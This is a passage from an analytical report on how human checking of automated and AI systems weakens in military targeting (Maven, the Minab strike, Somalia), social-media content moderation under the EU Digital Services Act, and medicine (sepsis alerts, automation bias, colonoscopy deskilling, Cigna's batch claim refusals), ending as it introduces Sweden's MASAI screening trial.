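CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that databases carried warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

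AI's role in the strike has not been established. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to human error in wartime. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes a September Bloomberg report in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among several preventable failures. These officials apparently knew more about the investigation, so their view deserves more weight than the one given in March. But the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November, and without them outsiders cannot check what "overreliance" means here.

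*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, gives more of Bloomberg's account. Staff using Maven reportedly built and vetted target lists in minutes, which used to take hours. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

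If Bloomberg's account is right, the failure resembles the one Snook described in the Black Hawk case. The staff relied on a check that the supplier did not think its software was meant to perform. More time might not have helped, because people who believe the software has already tested the data have little reason to test it again.

In CNN's account, by contrast, commanders received a warning and overrode it, which is almost the opposite of trusting a machine too much. Both accounts can be true if commanders dismissed warnings in one part of the system while staff elsewhere assumed that Maven would raise any problem. The two failures would need different remedies, because a better automated warning would help people who had none but would do little about commanders who were prepared to ignore one.

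Staff cuts may also have mattered. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90 per cent, and that Central Command's team had fallen from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A reviewer assigned mainly to look for schools and hospitals might have caught the error with or without AI, since commercial satellite images from 2018 showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. The Defense Secretary ordered this reduction in checking; it did not develop gradually through habit.

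### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike is not enough evidence to judge whether AI generally makes targeting worse. Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian casualties, tried a broader comparison in November 2026. Shabibi, who conducted the study, compared Airwars's records of alleged American strikes in the two years before December 2017 with those in the two years after. He chose that month because, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, it was when the US military introduced Maven's image recognition in Somalia.

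The number of strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's version of the study. Most of the increase in deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a rise of about a third in deaths per strike.

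The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties also rose, from roughly one in seven to more than one in five. But one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine strikes, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

The larger problem is that the rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived. The Trump administration declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and loosened a rule that had required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without AI. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so Shabibi could not compare strikes with and without it.

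In The Intercept's version of the report, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) stresses that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair reply to officials and companies who promise greater precision, because they bear the burden of proof. But the same data are too weak to show that Maven increased harm.

The study is more informative about the conditions in which the military introduced the technology. Manson reports that the first models detected objects in new terrain with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and at times less than 10 per cent, although these figures are not specific to Somalia. Colin Carroll, who managed Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts. If the US military introduced an unreliable tool just as it relaxed approval requirements,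 officers there may have formed their first habits of reviewing AI output under an unusually low standard. It is unknown whether they took those habits to later wars.

### Could the software leave more time for judgment?

Supporters of these systems argue that they give analysts more time for analysis. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before such technology, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software collects the data, analysts can in principle check each target much more thoroughly. CSIS also argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but it supports this claim with measures of speed, not accuracy.

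The argument is sound, but the benefit depends on how commanders use the time saved. If Cukor's figure is applied literally to the cells in the exercise comparison, 2,000 people who spend 3 per cent of their time on analysis do as much of it as 60 full-time analysts. A cell of 20 who never had to collect data would do as much as 20. For the same number of targets, the smaller cell would have a third as much time to analyse each one, even with every member analysing all day. The figures are rough, since Cukor was not describing the 2003 cell and many of its members had other jobs. But they show how an army can relieve its analysts of nearly all data collection and still end up with less human judgment per target.

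With the same staff and the same number of targets, each target could get up to 33 times as much analysis as before, and still about three times as much if the number of targets rose tenfold. Commanders could use the gain to review each target more carefully, but Rasmussen's model predicts that they will mostly use it to increase output, since strikes are easier to count than errors.

Faster information can also protect people. According to The Washington Institute, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the US Air Force's special operations, credited AI with cutting the time needed to get threat warnings into the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This benefit to aircrews is a reason not to judge the technology only by the strikes it supports, but it has no direct bearing on whether anyone checks those strikes properly.

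Targeting errors also got past human review before AI was involved, so AI-assisted targeting should not be compared with an idealized past. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The Central Intelligence Agency had picked the wrong building while trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to catch such errors did not show that the embassy had moved there. The case closely resembles Minab, but AI could not be blamed for it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warned that AI which merely copies existing tasks could speed up that kind of error.

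An outdated database entry is as wrong at ten strikes a day as at 1,000, but a faster pace gives people less chance to question it and lets one faulty source affect more strikes before anyone learns of the problem. After Minab, Bloomberg reported, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The function could raise the standard of oversight if officers use it as a second check. If they substitute it for their own checking, they will depend on it as some of Central Command's staff reportedly depended on the earlier version.

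Lewis thinks the greatest risk is that no one will check the answer afterwards. The American military does this check through a three-stage damage assessment, and the last stage reviews all the relevant intelligence. After the Minab strike, the first two stages were complete within a week. The third had not begun by early July, according to Cohen's sources, who called its absence unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that a separate investigation was meant to replace it. But Central Command restricted the findings to a handful of officers, so other commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

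## What counts as human review in content moderation?

Content moderation means deciding which posts, videos, advertisements and accounts break a platform's rules. Deleting the wrong post is far less serious than bombing the wrong building, but it is easier to study because the people affected can complain. Software makes most moderation decisions on large social networks, and European law now requires the companies to publish figures about them. Software also chooses which cases reach a reviewer, so a platform can drastically reduce human review without any reviewer becoming less careful.

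### How a post reaches a reviewer

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes moderation on the company's largest network. One kind of software limits how fast an account can post, which stops bots. Another usually removes exact or near copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules. AI models estimate how likely new material is to break a particular rule. They may then leave a post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Software also puts severe, fast-spreading and probable violations first in the reviewers' queue. Users can report posts and appeal against decisions. The reviewers' decisions help train the models.

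In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content in the EU, 81 per cent of them automatically. The automated share was over 99 per cent for spam but only 15 per cent for bullying and harassment and 11 per cent for violence and incitement, where decisions probably depend more on context. Without spam, the overall share falls to 66 per cent. A change in a platform's automation rate may therefore reflect how much spam it removed more than how it uses reviewers.

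### What a threshold does

Engineers can change the threshold score above which a platform removes posts automatically. Suppose a model flags a million posts and scores each for how likely it is to break the rules. Of the 500,000 posts that score at least 0.98, 99 per cent break the rules. The rate is 94 per cent for the 200,000 that score between 0.90 and 0.98, and 60 per cent for the 300,000 that score lower. Reviewers decide the posts that are not removed automatically, taking 30 seconds over each and getting 5 per cent wrong.

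| | Threshold 0.98 | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.90, and reviewers see only the most viewed third of their queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed automatically | 500,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Posts a person sees | 500,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Hours of review | 4,170 | 2,500 | 830 |
| Acceptable posts removed | 11,600 | 23,000 | 19,000 |
| Violating posts left up | 18,400 | 9,000 | 123,000 |

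Lowering the threshold saves 40 per cent of the reviewers' time. It also doubles the number of acceptable posts removed and halves the number of violating posts left up. The total number of mistakes hardly changes, so a platform that published only its overall accuracy would report 97.0 per cent before and 96.8 per cent after. But reviewers catch only 83 per cent of the model's false alarms, down from 92 per cent, because the model removes more posts without review.

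The last column adds a queue rule that leaves less-viewed posts up without review. This could be a sensible use of scarce staff if hardly anyone sees those posts. But the published rules about what users may post are the same in all three columns, so users could not tell which arrangement applied to them.

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would generally wait for a user's report before acting on less serious violations, and that it would require much higher confidence before its systems removed a post. It relaxed some of its published rules at the same time, so the effect of the new threshold is hard to isolate.

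### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

The Covid-19 pandemic reduced YouTube's review staff and forced it to decide quickly how to moderate videos. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that YouTube could limit removals to what the remaining staff could check, which would leave more harmful videos up, or let software remove more and accept more mistakes. It chose the second option. In the second quarter of 2020, removals more than doubled from the previous quarter, and removals of videos that the software flagged as possible violent extremism or child endangerment more than tripled.

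TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and the share that succeeded rose from 25 to 50 per cent. YouTube restored about 161,000 videos, roughly four times as many as in the previous quarter. By September, it planned to give human moderators a larger role again, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020), which cites a Financial Times report.

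These results resemble the effect of the lower threshold in the example. They don't show that software was worse than people at the same task, because YouTube had deliberately chosen to remove more videos. They also don't give the full error rate. The restored videos were only 1.4 per cent of the 11.4 million removed, but fewer than 3 per cent of removals led to an appeal, and some owners of wrongly removed videos surely didn't appeal. The policy also had benefits, since 44 per cent of the removed videos came down before anyone had watched them.

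YouTube treated removal without human review as an exception. It put extra staff on appeals and mostly withheld "strikes", its usual penalty for breaking the rules, in these cases. It also explained publicly why it was accepting more errors. These steps suggest that human review was still the norm at YouTube.

The appeals gave YouTube clear evidence within a quarter, much sooner than the Army got it from Patriot. But YouTube might have brought reviewers back without that evidence, because it had always said that it would redeploy them as they became able to work. It also planned to send them to the "highest impact areas", which would not necessarily restore every earlier check.

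### What the European figures count

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish regular reports on moderation. They must also send a "statement of reasons" to a public database each time they restrict a user's content or account. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports with the database for eight large social networks in the second half of 2025. The networks had submitted 630 million statements.

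The sources often disagree about whether a person was involved. TikTok marked 91 per cent of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although their own reports described extensive automation. Pinterest marked 99 per cent of its decisions as partly automated in the database but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere. X recorded almost no automation, even though it dated practically all its decisions to the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. They conclude that companies interpret "solely", "partially" and "non-automated" differently.

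Some cases are hard to classify even for a company acting in good faith. Meta reports that people review every notice of illegal content that users submit under the Act. But when several notices concern the same content, it applies the first manual decision to the duplicates. This is a reasonable way to avoid contradictory decisions. But if software removes 10,000 copies of an image because a reviewer once rejected the original, a company could count this as 10,000 human decisions or as one human decision and 9,999 automated ones.

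Error rates depend just as much on what companies count. Facebook reported that its automated moderation was 100 per cent accurate, after rounding, but had a recall of only 52 per cent, meaning that it found about half of the violating content. Both figures can be true because most posts break no rule. If one post in 1,000 broke a rule, software that missed half the violations and made no other mistakes would be 99.95 per cent accurate. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15 per cent for users' content and 99.96 per cent for advertisements, a gap so large that it probably reflects different methods of counting.

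TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, 93.8 per cent of them automatically, and said 97.6 per cent of the automated decisions were accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The remaining 2.4 per cent would be about 2.5 million mistakes. In the first half of 2026, the automated share was 94.1 per cent, Social Media Today reported. TikTok (2025) reported only 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025, but that total did not yet include comments, so the increase does not show that enforcement became stricter.

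Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, which would allow up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion posts. The number of removals is a more useful denominator. For the first half of 2025, Meta reported that it had later reversed 4.1 per cent of automated actions on the two networks combined. The rate for ordinary Facebook content was higher in every official EU language, ranging from 5.9 per cent in Slovenian to 24.7 per cent in Maltese. The combined figure is probably lower because it includes accounts, which Facebook's software closes in enormous numbers.

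A low reversal rate does not necessarily mean the software is accurate. Italian had 343 dedicated reviewers and a reversal rate of 23.1 per cent, while Irish had none and a rate of 6.3 per cent. The software may be more accurate in Irish than in Italian, but it is at least as likely that fewer Irish-speaking users appealed or that nobody was available to recognise the mistakes.

### From an emergency measure to a business plan

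Meta now presents reduced human review as an improvement, whereas YouTube had described it as a regrettable necessity. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, Meta said that large language models had detected celebrity impersonation better than its existing software and its human reviewers in one test. It planned to use less human review where software could do the work and to keep people for the most sensitive and difficult decisions. In March 2026 it announced that it would also rely less on outside companies that supply moderators (The Star, *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI*, 2026).

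Language models had already taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review by June, according to the Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Meta planned to cut human review of some types of content by more than 90 per cent before the end of the year. Yet it did not plan to change its rules for users, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*.

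Meta has also automated checks on its own products. In 2025 NPR reported that the company planned to let AI handle up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments, in which staff had examined new features for harm to privacy and safety before launch. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions. Somebody still has to decide which features are low-risk, and a risky feature wrongly classed as low-risk would not be reviewed by the people most likely to find the problem.

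TikTok has cut its human workforce too. It had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down 41 per cent from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Its July 2026 cuts were the second in two years to affect trust and safety staff, and reached Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). A month later it announced that it would close its Nashville office and cut 250 jobs, including moderators' jobs (Hutchinson, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, 2026, citing The New York Times).

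Job cuts are an imperfect measure of automation. TikTok added 64 EU moderators in the first half of 2026, and *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that the platforms were moving some of the work elsewhere as well as turning to AI. A moderator in a lower-wage country may review as carefully as one in Dublin, though perhaps with less knowledge of local language and politics.

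The companies' managers seem to have accepted a lower minimum of human checking for first decisions, but not all of the moderators have agreed. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes dismissed TikTok workers fighting the cuts, partly over the risk to users' safety. They also had jobs to defend, but their objection means that not everyone in the industry accepts the lower minimum as a standard yet.

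### A person for every complaint?

The EU's Digital Services Act requires human involvement when platforms decide complaints, but not when they make the original decision. Under Article 20, users can complain about a platform's decision to restrict their content or account, or about its refusal to act on something they reported. Paragraph 6 requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

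The Act's wording allows more than one arrangement. A person might decide each complaint, or software might propose an answer that a person confirms. A platform might even argue that staff supervise the process if they check samples and can intervene, although "not solely" seems to require some human contribution to each decision. The Act doesn't specify how large that contribution must be, a question courts have also faced under data protection law.

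Meta says it uses human reviewers to comply with Article 20, and the Financial Times reported that people usually handle its appeals. The workload is manageable for a company of its size. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received about 8 million EU complaints about removed content, closed accounts and rejected user reports, or about 44,000 a day. If each took a minute, about 120 people reviewing for six hours a day could handle them. At five minutes each, it would take about 610 people, fewer than the 635 reviewers Meta listed for German alone.

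The median complaint on Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours to decide, but that includes waiting time, so it doesn't show how long a reviewer spent on the case. But Facebook restored about 35 items for every 100 complaints about removed content, and across all platforms users won 30 per cent of 165 million appeals in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). If reviewers had merely confirmed the software's decisions, they would have reversed hardly any of them.

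Some of those reversals may still have involved little individual judgment. For cybersecurity, Facebook received 41,393 complaints and restored 38,730 items, which looks more like the correction of one faulty filter than thousands of separate reviews. For hateful conduct, where context matters more, it restored only 12 items per 100 complaints. This could mean the first decisions were better or the second review was too brief to find the mistakes.

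What the reviewer can see also matters. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes a preliminary finding in which the European Commission faulted Meta's appeals process because users could not add explanations or evidence. A reviewer who sees only the post that the software assessed may not learn that a violent video came from a news report, or that an apparent insult was a joke between friends. The Patriot crew had a similar problem when their second check gave them no independent information.

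Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists removed posts, suspended accounts and potentially harmful content left online among the disputes it accepts. In the cases on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that such bodies closed in the first half of 2025, they overturned 52 per cent of the platforms' decisions. But their decisions are not binding, and Meta reported implementing the outcome in only 32 per cent of Facebook disputes. People who use these bodies probably have unusually strong cases, so the 52 per cent figure cannot be used to estimate the platforms' overall error rate, though it does suggest that internal review leaves many mistakes uncorrected.

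Article 20 requires human review only when someone complains. Facebook received about nine complaints for every 100 removals of ordinary content. A platform that moves its reviewers from first decisions to complaints can comply fully with paragraph 6, even though the reviewers will see a much smaller share of what its software removes.

### Are people the better judges?

Scale is the platforms' most obvious argument for automation, but it is a stronger argument for using software to find posts than for letting software remove them without a person's confirmation. Nobody could read the hundreds of billions of items that people post on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, so software has to do most of the searching. The 630 million restrictions in the European database amount to 3.4 million a day. At 30 seconds each, about 4,800 people reviewing for six hours a day could check them all. The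 true number would be higher because the database omits many decisions, and reviewers would spend most of their time on obvious spam. Waiting for a person would also leave some dangerous material online for longer. A platform could avoid much of this work and delay by requiring confirmation only for categories such as harassment, where the software is less reliable.

Automation can also spare reviewers from repeatedly watching abuse and violence, which is a strong reason to use it for copies of known material. The benefit is less certain for the reviewers who remain, because if software handles the easy cases and people keep the "most sensitive and difficult" ones, each reviewer may see fewer disturbing posts in total but have less routine work between those posts.

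Software should also be more consistent, since two reviewers may disagree about a post that a model would treat the same way every time. But a faulty model repeats its mistake everywhere. Meta acknowledged that a bug briefly more than doubled its wrongful removals in late 2025.

Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that "skeleton teams" struggled to correct the errors. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their account and includes Meta's reply that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 per cent more violations. The employees' evidence is anecdotal, but it is compatible with Meta's average, because software that does much better than people in English could still do worse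 in Maltese.

Meta's comparison also depends on the conditions its human reviewers worked under. If they had to decide in seconds, the software may only have beaten people working to a standard the company had already lowered. A fairer test would add reviewers who have enough time and reviewers who work with the software, because platforms seldom have to choose between a model alone and a person alone.

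Human reviewers are also needed to measure how well the software works. Before Meta launches an automated system, the system records what it would have done, and people check the results. After launch, Meta monitors appeals, which mainly reveal mistakes that somebody noticed and challenged. Meta has also begun using AI to help estimate how much violating content remains on its platforms. If the same kind of model removes posts and estimates what was missed, both can miss the same violations. In late 2025, Meta's estimate of how much nudity and sexual activity Instagram users saw rose because improved training changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

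## How do clinical routines change the checking of AI?

In medicine, researchers can often find out whether a human check worked. A biopsy or later diagnosis may show that a clinician was wrong to accept the software's suggestion, whereas a platform may never learn that it removed a harmless post. Medical researchers have found several ways that checking gets worse without anyone intending it. In a large Swedish trial, a screening service deliberately reduced checking and measured the effect.

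### Alarms that are mostly false

Hospital software warns doctors when they prescribe drugs that may interact or trigger a patient's allergy. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts, depending on the study. Many alerts don't matter for the patient concerned, and even a careful doctor would dismiss those. A high override rate is therefore not proof of alert fatigue, the usual explanation, in which clinicians stop paying attention because there are too many alerts.

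The same difficulty arises with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a sepsis model into its system. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays, yet missed 67 per cent of the patients who had sepsis. Only about 12 per cent of the alerts were right, so a nurse who ignored them all would usually have been correct and would have had little reason to look closely at the next one.

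Other tests gave similar results on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65 for the model. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in individual tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so a hospital could not assume the model would work as well there as it had elsewhere.

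Epic released a second version in November 2022, which trains on each hospital's own data (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). It is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But the study also found a low share of correct alerts and a heavy burden on staff, so most alerts still seem to be false.

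False alarms are common because real cases are rare, as with Patriot's missile warnings. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 80 per cent of them along with 15 per cent of the others. The model will flag 40 patients with sepsis and about 143 without, so nearly four in five alerts will be false.

The same study recommends that hospitals test the model locally and silence some of its alerts. Silencing alerts, like ignoring them, means that fewer cases are checked, but it leaves a record. A hospital that switches off one kind of alert can count how many of the affected patients later develop sepsis, and switch it back on if there are too many. If each nurse has privately learned which alerts to ignore, the hospital doesn't know what its working standard is.

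### Following a wrong suggestion

Clinicians who read images with AI often trust the software too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

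| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The effect appeared within 50 images, so it doesn't take months of routine to develop. A department could therefore adopt AI with a strict standard of review and still miss most of its errors from the first day.

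The figures exaggerate the effect in one respect, because they compare reading with wrong suggestions to reading with right ones, which presumably helped some readers, rather than to unaided reading. The error rate was also artificially high, since few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. If the product erred less often, radiologists might trust it more and catch a smaller share of its errors.

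Later experiments suggest that the danger depends on the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for brain aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked an aneurysm where none existed. Inexperienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable 63 per cent of the time without these false marks, but only 23 per cent of the time with them. Very experienced readers did so 63 per cent of the time in both cases. This is reassuring about experts, but each group produced only 30 such ratings. A false mark may also be easier to reject than a wrong overall rating, because an expert can examine the marked spot.

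A warning may not protect even experts from bad AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice after being told that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions in hard cases. A hospital that measured only average accuracy would have counted the tool as a success, with some justification, but missed that its staff were getting worse at the hard cases, where they most needed their own judgment.

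Doctors who agree with an AI's wrong suggestion are not always deferring to it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. That definition includes trainees who would have made the same mistake alone, so researchers need unaided answers for comparison.

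Asking people why they changed their minds also helps. The trainee radiologists in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* said they sometimes changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they kept their rating but became more confident in it, the main reason was trust in the AI. A radiologist who reports being surer after consulting the AI may therefore not have looked at the image again.

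### Does using AI weaken unaided skill?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice people need to supervise it. Designers automate the routine work and expect an operator to take over when something unusual happens. But skills fade without use, and the operator needs more skill than usual when taking over.

Colonoscopy offers a way to test part of this argument. A doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had performed without AI, some before their Polish centres introduced it and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier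 examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. If the patients were otherwise similar, the doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the people in whom they would once have found them.

That condition is uncertain because the study was observational. Nobody randomly assigned patients to the earlier or later period, or to examination with or without AI. For example, if the doctors tended to use AI for higher-risk patients, they would have found fewer adenomas in the other patients even if their skill had not declined.

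A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. In both groups, chance could explain the difference between the results before and after AI.

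The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided performance fell, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. They cite research in which doctors moved their eyes over less of the image when AI was helping, a habit that could plausibly carry over to unaided examinations. Even if they are right, that is little help to a hospital that has no plans to remove the AI.

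The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real decline. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from about 28 to 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. The trial lasted from 2021 to 2025, so these doctors may also have improved through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill from using AI.

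Neither study measured how well doctors notice growths that the AI has failed to mark, which is the skill that matters most for oversight. A doctor could become worse at searching the whole bowel unaided and still be good at this, or the reverse. Measuring this skill would require recordings in which researchers already know what the AI missed.

If skill does fade, checking can get worse while everyone's idea of proper checking stays the same. Measuring how long doctors take would not detect the decline. In Norway, both groups took longer to withdraw the camera when they used AI, but the experienced doctors found no more polyps. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion essay, recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise without the autopilot, which seems sensible where a hospital can measure the results. The essay's broader claim that better AI can weaken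 oversight is plausible, but its evidence is mostly AI test scores and older flight-simulator studies, which don't track reviewers' skill over time.

### Cigna's refusals by the batch

At Cigna, by contrast, the question was whether doctors had any chance to use their skill. The PxDx case concerned 300,000 refusals over two months. At 1.2 seconds each, these would have taken the company's doctors 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 70 doctors.

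This apparently resulted from the system's design rather than from doctors slowly growing careless. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to find savings, told ProPublica how his team had designed it. Normally, a nurse screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it before the company refused it, a process that could cost a few hundred dollars. For cheap tests, paying the claim cost less than reviewing it. PxDx made refusal cheap because claims on its list were, in Muney's words, "not reviewed by a doc or nurse". A former executive said that Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea.

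Before PxDx, Cigna had paid some of the same claims without reading the patient's file. These included every claim for a test for nerve damage, which it considered adding to the PxDx list in 2014. It expected the change to produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. Nobody would read the files in either case, but skipping the review would matter much more once a claim could be refused, because the patient might have to pay for the mistake.

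Cigna has since defended PxDx more fully than it did in its first reply to ProPublica. It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it handles, and applies only after treatment. It adds that most patients don't have to pay after a refusal, and that their doctor can resubmit the claim with a corrected code. Cigna also maintains that medical directors do review claims whose codes don't match.

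Most of this is relevant to how much harm PxDx caused, but it doesn't explain what a doctor could have reviewed in 1.2 seconds. Even a small percentage of refusals can affect many people. If the 94 per cent figure held during those two months, the 300,000 refusals would have come from about five million claims handled by PxDx.

Codes can also leave out the reason for a test. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read the record and found the test justified. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal, so its appeal figures could look good even if many refusals were wrong.

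Cigna's slower reviews provide better evidence of what its doctors considered adequate. According to a 2024 ProPublica investigation reposted by PNHP, an American doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, company dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive procedure in advance. Debbie Day, a former medical director, recalled colleagues telling her, "We can't do these cases in four minutes." If her account is accurate, these doctors still held a higher standard than the dashboard allowed. Day also alleged that speed affected raises and bonuses, while Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors, according to the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive. Tying pay to speed can make doctors work faster even while they still think the reviews should take longer.

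### A reduction tested in advance

Sweden's MASAI trial also saved doctors' time, but the researchers counted the cancers that the new procedure missed. Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 to breast screening, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Breast radiologists are scarce, and few of the women have cancer. The trial tested whether AI could choose which mammograms needed a second reader.

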